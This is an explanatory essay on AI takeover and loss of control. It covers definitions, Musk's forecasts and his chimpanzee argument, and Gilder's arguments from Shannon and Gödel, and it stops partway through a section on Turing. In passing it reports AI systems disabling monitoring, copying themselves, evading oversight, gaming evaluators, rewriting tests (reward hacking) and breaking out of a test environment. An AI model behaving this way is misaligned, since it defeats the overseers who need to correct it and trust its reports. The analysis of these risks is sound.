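# Could AI Take Control from Humans? Why Experts Disagree

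## What does it mean for humans to lose control to AI or be enslaved by it?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's will. Researchers usually treat it as one form of a wider risk called loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Nothing that severe has happened, and people who have thought about it for years disagree on whether it could. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, puts the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10 to 20 percent. George Gilder, an American writer on technology and economics, believes that machines cannot have minds and therefore cannot threaten human minds.

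Specialists also disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that some experts consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Four different outcomes

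People often say "AI will take over", "AI will enslave us" and "AI will kill us all" as if these were the same prediction. They describe different events:

- Extinction means that every human dies. For example, an AI system that runs biological laboratories could release a pathogen that nobody survives.
- Enslavement means that whoever or whatever holds power keeps people alive and forces them to work or obey. For example, AI systems that control the supply of food and electricity could ration both to the people who maintain their data centres.
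- Forcible takeover means that AI systems seize decisive power against people's will. For example, thousands of copies of one system could break into military and financial networks and lock the operators out.
- Gradual handing over means that people pass decisions to AI systems, one after another, until they can no longer take them back. For example, a government could let AI systems draft its budgets and run its courts until no official understands the work well enough to resume it.

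Forcible takeover and gradual handover are ways humans could lose power, while extinction and enslavement are things that could happen to them, so these outcomes can occur together or separately. AI systems could take over and leave people alive and fairly comfortable. A terrorist who builds a pathogen with a chatbot's help could cause extinction even though the chatbot did exactly as he asked. A human dictator with an AI police force could enslave a population without any AI system being in charge. People could also survive a permanent loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes irreversible outcomes ranging from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

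Researchers also distinguish between active and passive loss of control. In an active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by disabling their monitoring software or copying themselves to computers that their developers do not own. In a passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, which can happen without any AI system resisting them. One detailed version of the passive case, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and political influence, is called gradual disempowerment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, counts both kinds as loss of control. It also includes a case that does not fit neatly into either kind, in which people deliberately release highly autonomous AI systems and leave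 them to run.

Experts define "loss of control" differently, which affects whether they would say it has already happened. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and their main analysis covers only active loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), more broadly covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for any length of time. If an AI system evaded its operators for an afternoon before they shut it down, the incident could plausibly fall under the European definition but not the stricter one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that a search of the AI literature and other safety-critical industries found no common, clear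 definition, even though California already includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI must report.

None of these definitions mentions a mind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list deception and evasion of oversight among the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control, and they define each one by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious. Gilder denies that a system without a mind could do enough of these things to take power, and the definitions do not settle whether he is right.

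### How developers make an AI model, and what makes it an agent

Most of the worry about active loss of control starts from how developers build current AI. An ordinary computer program consists of instructions that a person wrote, but a current AI model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units. A huge collection of numbers, called weights, determines how strongly each unit influences others, and no one chooses these numbers by hand.

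Training sets the network's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, a program gives the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word missing, compares the network's output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the output for that example would be closer. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information and can continue almost any text, but is not yet much use as an assistant.

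The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from human ratings or from automatic checks of whether code runs or a mathematical answer is right. Developers now also train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering.

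Developers choose an AI system's training data and scoring, so they shape its behaviour only indirectly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours will result. "Alignment" means both the effort to make an AI system behave as people intend and success in that effort. A system is misaligned when its behaviour tends to bring about something other than what its developers or users intend. Whose intentions count depends on the context. For example, a model that writes phishing emails for a fraudster is aligned with its user but badly misaligned with everyone else.

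Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe two experiments that illustrate how misalignment can arise. In one, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but not at answering correctly. The feedback was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. In the other, researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the system still went to the old location. The reward was suitable in this case, but it didn't distinguish between getting the coin and going to that spot during training. Neither result is alarming in itself, but the worry is that a far more capable system could make the same kind of error.

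A related term is reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a model asked to make a faulty program pass its tests might rewrite the tests.

A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using the internet, over many steps. Developers make one by wrapping a model in additional software called scaffolding. The model produces a command, the scaffolding executes it and feeds the result back, and the model produces the next command, often for hours and with little human involvement. If a chatbot produces a bad command, a person still has to read it and decide to type it in, whereas an agent executes it directly. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also include planning towards goals and delegating tasks to other agents in their definition, both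 of which add steps between a person's instruction and the outcome.

### AGI, superintelligence and p(doom)

Many predictions of takeover concern AI that does not exist yet, or whose existence is in dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The threshold varies by source. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues require most cognitive work, while Bengio, Clare and colleagues require all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system that does most office work well but fails at the rest would be AGI under only the first definition, so two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI.

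Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The singularity is a supposed point after which machines improve themselves so fast that humans cannot keep up. A person can believe in AGI and reject the singularity, for instance because they expect research to stay slow and expensive whether humans or machines do it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power to shape its future. The second part of that definition covers both enslavement and a comfortable but irreversible dependence on machines. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates are personal judgements, and people attach different events and deadlines to them. Someone who counts only extinction before 2050 will give a lower figure than someone who counts any permanent loss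 of power at any date, even if they agree about everything else. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is for annihilation, so it can't be compared directly with estimates for existential catastrophe in general.

### Butler in 1863, Turing in 1951

The fear of losing control to machines is much older than AI. In June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. Charles Darwin had published his theory of evolution less than four years earlier, and Butler applied it to steam engines and watches. He suggested that machines were a new kingdom of life. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and Butler compared this to natural selection in plants and animals. He thought the process would eventually produce humanity's successors.

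Butler expected the machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. They would treat us kindly because they would need us to build, feed and repair them. He admitted that this protection depended on the machines' inability to reproduce by themselves, and that people were working to give them that ability. He already saw servitude around him, writing that "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them". He proposed destroying every machine immediately. If that had become impossible, he added, it proved that the enslavement had begun and that people had accepted it.

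Butler's letter is too playful to read as a sober forecast (it includes a joke about the courtship of steam engines), but it describes how people could be enslaved without any machine giving an order or attacking anyone. People become servants because they want what machines provide, and then cannot do without it. In the terms above, this is a gradual handover that ends in something like enslavement, without a forcible takeover.

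Butler reused the letter for a chapter of his 1872 novel *Erewhon* (Osborne, *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*). Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, took up the idea from the novel. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes two radio talks that Turing gave in about 1951. In one, he said that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and that even if we kept them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger remote but not astronomically remote, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

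The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, opens by questioning the commonplace that nobody can make a machine think. Turing then assumed that thinking machines were possible and drew out the consequences. Once such machines existed, they would probably soon outstrip human powers; they would not die; and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, we should "expect the machines to take control", in the way that *Erewhon* describes. (In the novel itself they never do.)

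Gonçalves interprets the passage as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their positions, and argues that Turing hoped intelligent machines would spread power more widely. On this reading, Turing still believed that the machines were possible. The remark is therefore decent evidence that a founder of the field thought machines could conceivably take control, but much weaker evidence that he dreaded it.

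### The range of positions today

Present-day views run roughly from flat denial to near certainty:

- Takeover is impossible. Gilder holds this view.
- Takeover is possible, but unlikely or manageable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong here.
- Takeover is likely enough to demand action now. Musk holds this view, and so does Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report.
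- Takeover is near certain if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are its best-known defenders.

The middle two positions are closer than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor both contributed to the report that Bengio chaired, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. No particular probability separates the two positions either. Two people could each put the chance of a takeover at 5 percent, and one might call that unlikely and carry on while the other called it intolerable. Their reactions would depend on how burdensome they think precautions would be and whether they expect a second chance. The last position differs because it is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares argue about what would follow if someone built superintelligence by present methods, and a person could accept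 their claim while expecting that nobody will do so.

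## What does Elon Musk expect, and on what grounds?

Elon Musk expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by about 2031, and he thinks it unlikely that people will still be in control in 2036. He also thinks the most likely result is enormous material abundance. He reached this position over about twelve years, during which he helped found OpenAI, started xAI and sued OpenAI.

### From the demon to the Labrador

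In October 2014, Musk told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon. Fox News (2014) reported that Musk considered international oversight of AI but did not name a specific threat. He was already investing in AI research. According to Silicon UK, he said he did so to keep an eye on developments and did not expect commercial results.

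Musk later testified about a conversation with Larry Page, one of Google's founders. According to Geo News' *Elon Musk warns of 'apocalyptic' AI risks in OpenAI trial*, Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page replied that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about machines. If Musk's account of this private conversation is accurate, the two men agreed that AI might replace humanity but disagreed about whether that would be bad. Evidence about AI's abilities could not settle that disagreement.

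In 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation, and he gave it $38 million. He says he wanted a counterweight to Google. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that in 2018 he asked his co-founders to put him in charge of OpenAI, either as majority owner of a new for-profit arm or by making it part of Tesla, and that they refused. He left the board later that year. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI, and founded his own AI company, xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX.

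Musk's figure of 10 to 20 percent is more recent than his warnings. At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he gave it as the chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). In 2025, on a podcast with the American senator Ted Cruz, he gave the same figure for the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. "Goes bad" could cover much more than extinction, so the two statements may not be estimates of the same thing.

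In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked Musk about the figure twice in *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He first said only that the risk is "not zero", and the second time he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. He neither repeated the estimate nor withdrew it. NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* and International Business Times' *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) both reported that he still held to it, which goes beyond what he said. In a later interview, covered in Al Bayan's *تحذير خطير من إيلون ماسك.. 3 كوارث مرعبة تهدد بقاء البشر* (2026), he again gave no percentage, and listed runaway superintelligence, a natural catastrophe and a nuclear world war as things that could end civilisation's rise.

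Musk's attitude has changed more than his prediction. Minton Beddoes reminded him that about ten years earlier he had said that rapidly self-improving AI terrified him most, and that people would at best become its pet Labradors. "Labradors are pretty happy creatures," he replied. (Samuel Butler's letter of 1863 had already imagined machines keeping people as people keep dogs.) Musk now sees no way to stop AI, and thinks that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it. He recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels as the best picture of the future he had read. In them, vastly superior machine minds look after a prosperous humanity. When Minton Beddoes objected that the humans have little agency, Musk said that they have it "in their small way".

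Musk's p(doom) is hard to state because the future he thinks most likely, in which people live comfortably under machines they cannot overrule, might count as an existential catastrophe. If it does, his estimate would be above 50 percent. Musk would presumably disagree that it counts, because he doesn't regard being well looked after as a catastrophe. So he and someone with a p(doom) of 60 percent could expect the same events.

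### The trial against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for betraying the organisation's charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making company. The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. AP's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom over Elon Musk's Trial* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers at the start that the trial was not about AI's safety risks.

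Musk talked about AI's risks anyway. He said that AI was getting close to being as smart as any human and would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. He told the jury that AI could kill everyone, which he called the Terminator outcome, and that he would rather live in Star Trek. After one such remark, the judge cut him short, saying of the jury, "They got it. It's enough," according to SFist, a San Francisco news site. Without the jury present, she also said that Musk was creating a company in exactly the same field despite these risks.

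On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune, 2026), or on its defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival AI business (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict therefore has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, though the testimony is useful for checking Musk's forecasts.

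### The chimpanzee argument

Musk's main reason for expecting humans to lose control is a comparison. In the Economist interview he said that if AI is far more intelligent than people, "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". (He garbled the first half of the sentence, but his meaning is clear enough.) Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI will soon exceed the intelligence of all humans combined.
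2. The gap between that AI and a human will be wider than the gap between a human and a chimpanzee.
3. When the gap is that wide, the less intelligent side does not stay in charge.
4. Therefore humans will not stay in charge.

Musk adds that what happens to people afterwards depends on what the AI values. In an earlier interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he used the same comparison as a warning, saying that once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into very small habitats.

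The comparison does show that an intelligent species can ruin a less intelligent one as a side effect of doing something else. Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their size, but that has not helped them. People did most of the damage without hating chimpanzees, since they mainly wanted the land. An AI system wouldn't need to be malicious to do the same to people.

However, AI developers design, train and select their models, and chimpanzees did none of this to humans. Developers choose the training data and the scoring, run a model through many tests, discard the versions that behave badly, and control the electricity. If chimpanzees had spent a thousand generations breeding only the humans who brought them fruit, it would be much less obvious who should be in charge today.

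I don't think this objection defeats the argument, because selection only works on behaviour the selector can see. The chimpanzees in this story might end up with humans who love bringing fruit, or with humans who bring it only while a chimpanzee is watching. Developers have the same difficulty on a small scale. The system that learned to go to the coin's usual place behaved exactly like one that had learned to go to the coin itself, until researchers moved the coin.

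The analogy also leaves out how humans got their power. A single person in a forest has no authority over chimpanzees. Humans gained that authority through language, tools and large numbers, over many thousands of years. AI systems still need people to make their chips, run their power stations and repair their machines. Musk accepts part of this. He told Minton Beddoes that digital intelligence lacks "end effectors", meaning anything like hands, and that humanoid robots will supply them. Tesla is building those robots, so he is working to remove one of the main differences between the two cases.

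Finally, humans and chimpanzees are only one case, so comparing them cannot show how wide a gap in intelligence has to be before control fails. Among people, voters and shareholders often keep some control over officials and managers who know far more than they do. (Whether greater intelligence brings any wish to dominate is a separate dispute.) Premise 3 therefore seems plausible for a superior intelligence that nobody has shaped, but unproven for one that people have shaped. The argument depends on whether developers can reliably shape a system much cleverer than themselves, which the comparison cannot test because chimpanzees had no chance to shape humans.

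### Steven Pinker and the self-driving cars

In February 2018 Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, argued on a podcast that if Musk were serious about the threat he would stop building self-driving cars, which Pinker called the first kind of advanced AI people would see. Pinker said Musk doesn't worry about his cars deciding to drive across pavements and parks, mowing people down. Musk replied that if even Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow and general AI, humanity was "in deep trouble" (Morris, 2018, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker*).

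Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as driving or playing Go, while general AI is now usually called AGI. Musk said that general AI would have a million times more computing power and an "open-ended utility function". A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, and an open-ended one is not confined to a single job. Money, allies and laboratories might all be useful to a system with an open-ended goal, but not to a driving system, which only gets better at driving as it improves. So Musk could consistently think that his cars were harmless in this respect and that general AI was not.

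Musk had the better argument in this exchange, because Tesla's cars use narrow AI. But he now also sells Grok, xAI's chatbot, which writes software and answers questions on almost any subject, and he plans to put it into Tesla's robots. Grok has limits, but it is much closer to general AI than the cars' software is. If Pinker asked today why Musk is building the general AI he fears, Musk could not reply that he builds only narrow AI.

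His description of general AI also only partly fits current systems. Nobody writes an explicit utility function into a current chatbot, and it is unclear how closely a trained model resembles a system pursuing one fixed goal.

### Truth-seeking AI, brain implants and review by rivals

Musk has proposed three main ways to reduce the danger. He told Minton Beddoes that the most important thing for safety is that an AI be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious, and that such an AI would probably foster humanity. He seems to think a curious AI would find people interesting enough to keep. He offered little support for this beyond his own intuition, and the reasoning is weak, because a biologist can be intensely curious about mice and still dissect them. Musk also said that an AI should care about people and want them to prosper. That would help much more, but he did not explain how to achieve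 it.

Musk's own company, xAI, has had trouble with much simpler goals. In July 2025 its model, Grok, attacked Jews in posts on X, Musk's social network, and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff had to remove the posts. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) attributes the episode to Musk putting speed before safety. The episode shows that xAI could not yet reliably keep its model from behaving in ways the company plainly didn't want, though it was nothing like a takeover. A model's values are probably harder to get right than its outward behavior.

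The second remedy is to merge people with machines, for example through the brain implants that Musk's company Neuralink is developing. This addresses premise 2 of the chimpanzee argument, because the gap between people and AI may stay small if people can think with AI's help. But connecting a brain to a much faster system does not make the brain faster. If the machine does nearly all the thinking, the person might approve conclusions he cannot check, which is how a passive loss of control begins.

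Musk's third remedy is the most practical. Leading AI companies would hold a call about safety and security every week or every few weeks. Before any of them released a significantly more capable model, its competitors would get a week or two to test it, through an interface that lets them use the model without receiving a copy. If they found a danger and the developer did nothing about it, they would alert the government. Musk compares this to how an American film industry body rates films. He had suggested it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had just proposed a self-regulatory body for the AI industry. Musk wants Chinese companies to take part too, with warnings going to Washington and Beijing.

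His case for it rests on incentives. Few officials have the technical knowledge to judge a new model, whereas competitors have both the knowledge and a motive to report problems. At a conference in Los Angeles in September 2026 he said that companies should stop marking their own homework, according to The Paper's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a Chinese news report. (He had just endorsed the warning about risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though not the whole of Amodei's plan for slowing down.)

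A company might also exaggerate a fault to delay a rival's product, or overlook one because that rival will test the company's own model next month. A week is a short time to catch a model that behaves well during tests and badly elsewhere. Some dangers also arise before release. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that Musk recorded the interview a day or so before OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This happened during an internal evaluation, so a review timed to a model's public release might not have helped.

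Still, the proposal would change current practice. Six large companies already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not show one another unreleased models. xAI is not a member, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, though Musk could have it join before anyone agreed to the rest of his plan.

### Why he builds what he fears

Musk gives two reasons for building advanced AI. He wants to provide a counterweight so that no single company controls the technology. He also says he cannot stop its development alone and would rather take part than watch. He gave the biographer Walter Isaacson this second reason too, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Маск заявил о риске гибели цивилизации из-за нейросетей*. He told Minton Beddoes that one could be sad about AI's acceleration or "join the club".

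He also conceded that the last counterweight he created sped up the race, which weakens the first part. OpenAI was supposed to balance Google, but former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which Musk regards as the current leader, and he said that his actions had "really accelerated AI", though he hadn't meant them to. He could reply that a race among several companies is still safer than a monopoly. But Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers called as an expert witness, testified that the winner-take-all struggle over AI is itself a threat to humanity.

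Critics offer less flattering explanations. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) held that Musk had long taken both sides on AI. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observes that choosing to be optimistic serves his interests. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, thought his reason for having to build powerful AI before others do made no sense. Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, testified that Musk had wanted sole control of it, and OpenAI's lead lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, though both had an obvious interest in saying so.

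Musk makes a similar charge against people at OpenAI and Anthropic. At the September conference he mocked those who say their work has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they would like. SpaceX had sold shares to the public a few months earlier. Minton Beddoes told him that, judging by the company's prospectus, most of its future revenue would come from AI.

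Musk could still be right about the danger, but his motives make his word weaker evidence. His warnings can discredit his rivals and make the technology sound powerful, and his optimism can attract investors. It seems best to judge the chimpanzee argument as if someone with no financial stake had made it.

### Forecasts with dates

Musk has given dates for his predictions, so some of them can be checked. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). He had previously forecast that full AGI would not arrive until 2029.

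| When he said it | What he forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed, by his own later testimony |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than all humans | 2029 | Open |
| Spring 2026 | AI smarter than any human | 2027 at the earliest | Open |
| July 2026 | AI above the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 | Open |
| July 2026 | Humans probably not in control; money irrelevant | 2036 | Open |

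Musk's first forecast was wrong by his own account. In the spring of 2026, months after the deadline, he testified that AI was "getting close" to matching any human and might surpass everyone the following year. He has also pushed back his date for AI that outdoes all of humanity, although his wording varies. He said it was five years away in 2024 and gave about the same estimate in 2026.

Morris notes that Musk often predicts that things will happen sooner than they do, especially things he is trying to sell. Musk promised self-driving Teslas for years, first aimed to fly to Mars by 2024, and delivered the Cybertruck more than two years late. But several of these projects eventually produced something close to what he described, and AI has advanced very quickly since 2024. He now claims that AI writes software better than at least 90 percent of professional engineers. That falls far short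 of outdoing any human at everything, but the claim would have sounded extravagant a few years ago.

His record is a good reason to distrust the years 2031 and 2036, but a much weaker reason to distrust the argument, because the chimpanzee comparison doesn't depend on when AI becomes much more intelligent than humans. If AI passed the sum of human intelligence in 2050 instead, people would have more time to learn how to shape it, and premise 3 would be as uncertain as it is now.

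## Why does George Gilder hold that machines cannot take over?

George Gilder believes that machines cannot think at all, whereas Musk assumes in his chimpanzee comparison that they can become more intelligent than people. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2018), a research centre at Stanford University, Peter Robinson asked Gilder whether machines would never be smart enough to take over, or whether a takeover was impossible in principle. Gilder said it was impossible in principle, however smart they became.

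Gilder is a venture capitalist and economic writer who became known for *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a defence of capitalism. He co-founded the Discovery Institute in Seattle, which is best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that a rational agent designed living things. He made his case against thinking machines in *Life After Google* (2018) and *Gaming AI* (2020), and has repeated it in many interviews. If he could prove that a takeover is impossible, there would be no point in estimating its probability.

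### The Asilomar conference

*Life After Google* has a chapter on a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. Musk attended, along with AI researchers, executives and philosophers. In a Forbes interview quoted in Mind Matters' *George Gilder*, Gilder called the conference a kind of "intellectual nervous breakdown" and said that Musk had financed it. He said the people from Google had come to tell the world that the AI they were creating was the biggest threat to human survival.

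The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts 146 attendees, including Musk, Larry Page, Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) also lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Conn writes in *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) that researchers with grants from the institute met for two days, and then everyone discussed AI's opportunities and dangers for two and a half more. Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) records a panel on superintelligence with Musk, Bostrom, Demis Hassabis and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the singularity.

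Gilder is only partly right about the money. CSER (2015), a research centre that Musk advised, announced that he had given $10 million for research grants that the Future of Life Institute would run. In its annual report, the institute thanks him for a donation that kept the grants going, but it also thanks many other donors. Musk was clearly a major supporter of the hosts, but neither document says he paid for the conference.

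The conference produced 23 principles for AI research. The organisers drafted a list, attendees revised it in small groups, and the final version kept only principles that at least 90 percent of attendees supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Most of the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern subjects such as research funding, privacy and weapons. Only the last five cover longer-term issues. These include planning for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, and strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves.

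This is much calmer than Gilder's description. Some signatories also doubted the danger. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said he worried much more about job losses and about terrorists using AI than about an AI system deciding by itself to kill people.

Another of the principles is that, because experts disagree, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities. Gilder makes a very strong assumption about those limits, so he needs a strong argument for it. He thinks twentieth-century mathematics provides one.

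### Determinism and surprise

Gilder starts with Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon measured the information in a message by how unexpected the message is. If a message has probability *p*, it carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. A toss of a coin that always lands heads carries no information, a toss of a fair coin carries one bit, and an event with a 1 in 1,024 chance carries ten bits.

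Gilder argues that a machine always gives the same output for the same input, so its output contains no surprise and no information. He thinks creativity consists of surprise. In Mind Matters' *George Gilder explains what’s wrong with “Google Marxism”*, he says that a machine that surprises you is probably breaking down.

This argument has some basis in mathematics, since a deterministic program cannot produce more information than its instructions and inputs contain combined. But people also depend on the information they take in, and the limit is very high for a model trained on trillions of words. It is higher still for an agent that keeps reading new material from the internet.

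Surprise also depends on what the observer can predict. The trillionth digit of pi is determined, but someone who hasn't calculated it or looked it up can only guess. A chess program can work perfectly and still surprise its programmer repeatedly. Turing answered a similar argument in 1950 by remarking that machines often took him by surprise.

Most chatbots pick each word partly at random, so they aren't strictly deterministic. Gilder told Robinson that adding randomness doesn't help, since "randomness is minus information". By Shannon's measure, however, a completely random source produces the most information. Gilder may be thinking of noise on a telephone line, which does destroy part of a message. But randomness can be useful when something filters the results. A program can try a thousand random variations on a design and keep the one that works best, which may be one nobody had thought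 of.

Gilder rejects the theory of evolution, according to David Gerard's *Creationism on the Blockchain*, a hostile review of Gilder's *Life After Google*. That rejection is consistent with his argument that creativity requires a mind. If variation and selection produced human brains without a designer, then creativity can arise from a mindless process, and Gilder's argument fails.

Even if machines surprised people only when they were broken, people could still lose control of them. Gilder might call misalignment a breakdown, but it can still be dangerous.

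### Gödel's theorem

Gilder said the people at Asilomar "forgot Gödel," referring to Kurt Gödel, the Austrian logician who announced his first incompleteness theorem in 1930. In Gilder's version of the theorem, every logical system depends on propositions that it cannot prove. Robinson took this to mean that every human system of thought needs some reality outside itself, and Gilder agreed.

Gödel proved a narrower result about formal systems. A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and rules of proof, all specified so exactly that a machine could check any proof. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and strong enough for basic arithmetic, then there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

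Gödel constructed such a statement, usually called G, by representing proofs as numbers. G amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Showing that the system cannot disprove G either takes a little more work. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to every logical system. For example, arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, so every statement in it can be proved or disproved. Nor does the theorem imply that a system needs a mind outside it. If you add G to the axioms, the larger system will have a new unprovable statement. You can add that one too, and so on forever, but a computer could add them just as well.

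There is a more serious argument from Gödel's theorem to the conclusion that minds are not machines. The British philosopher John Lucas published it in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, in 1989 and 1994. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine could reproduce everything a human mathematician can prove. Its results would then be the theorems of some formal system, F.
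2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel statement, G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, and the supposition was false.

Most critics attack step 3. The mathematician knows that G is true only if she knows that F is consistent. She can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. A formal system that captured all of her mathematical reasoning would be enormously complicated, and she might have no way of telling whether it was consistent. She might not be consistent herself. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas could show at most that if we are machines, we cannot know which machines we are.

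The Swedish logician Torkel Franzén, whom Gerard quotes, objected to step 1, arguing that the theorem doesn't apply to human thought because human thought has no formally defined language, axioms or rules of inference. The same is largely true of a chatbot's answers. A chatbot runs on exact rules, but it produces guesses rather than proofs, and some of them are wrong. Turing made the related point in 1947 that such theorems limit machines that never make mistakes, but not how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make them.

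In *Will AI Succeed?*, William Rapaport (2022) argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is beyond computers, and that no such argument is generally accepted. Rapaport, a computer scientist, was writing one side of a planned debate book, so he isn't neutral. But he concludes only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI can't match human intelligence, not that it will.

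Even a sound version of the Lucas-Penrose argument would show only that people can recognise certain mathematical truths that machines can't prove. An AI system wouldn't need to recognise these truths to break into a computer network. Penrose's conclusion also differs from Gilder's. Penrose thinks the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, which leaves open the possibility that engineers could one day build a device that uses them too.

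### What Turing meant by an oracle

Gilder also says that Turing machines depend on "oracles outside the machine to program them". A Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer that Turing described in 1936, follows a table of instructions and needs no oracle.

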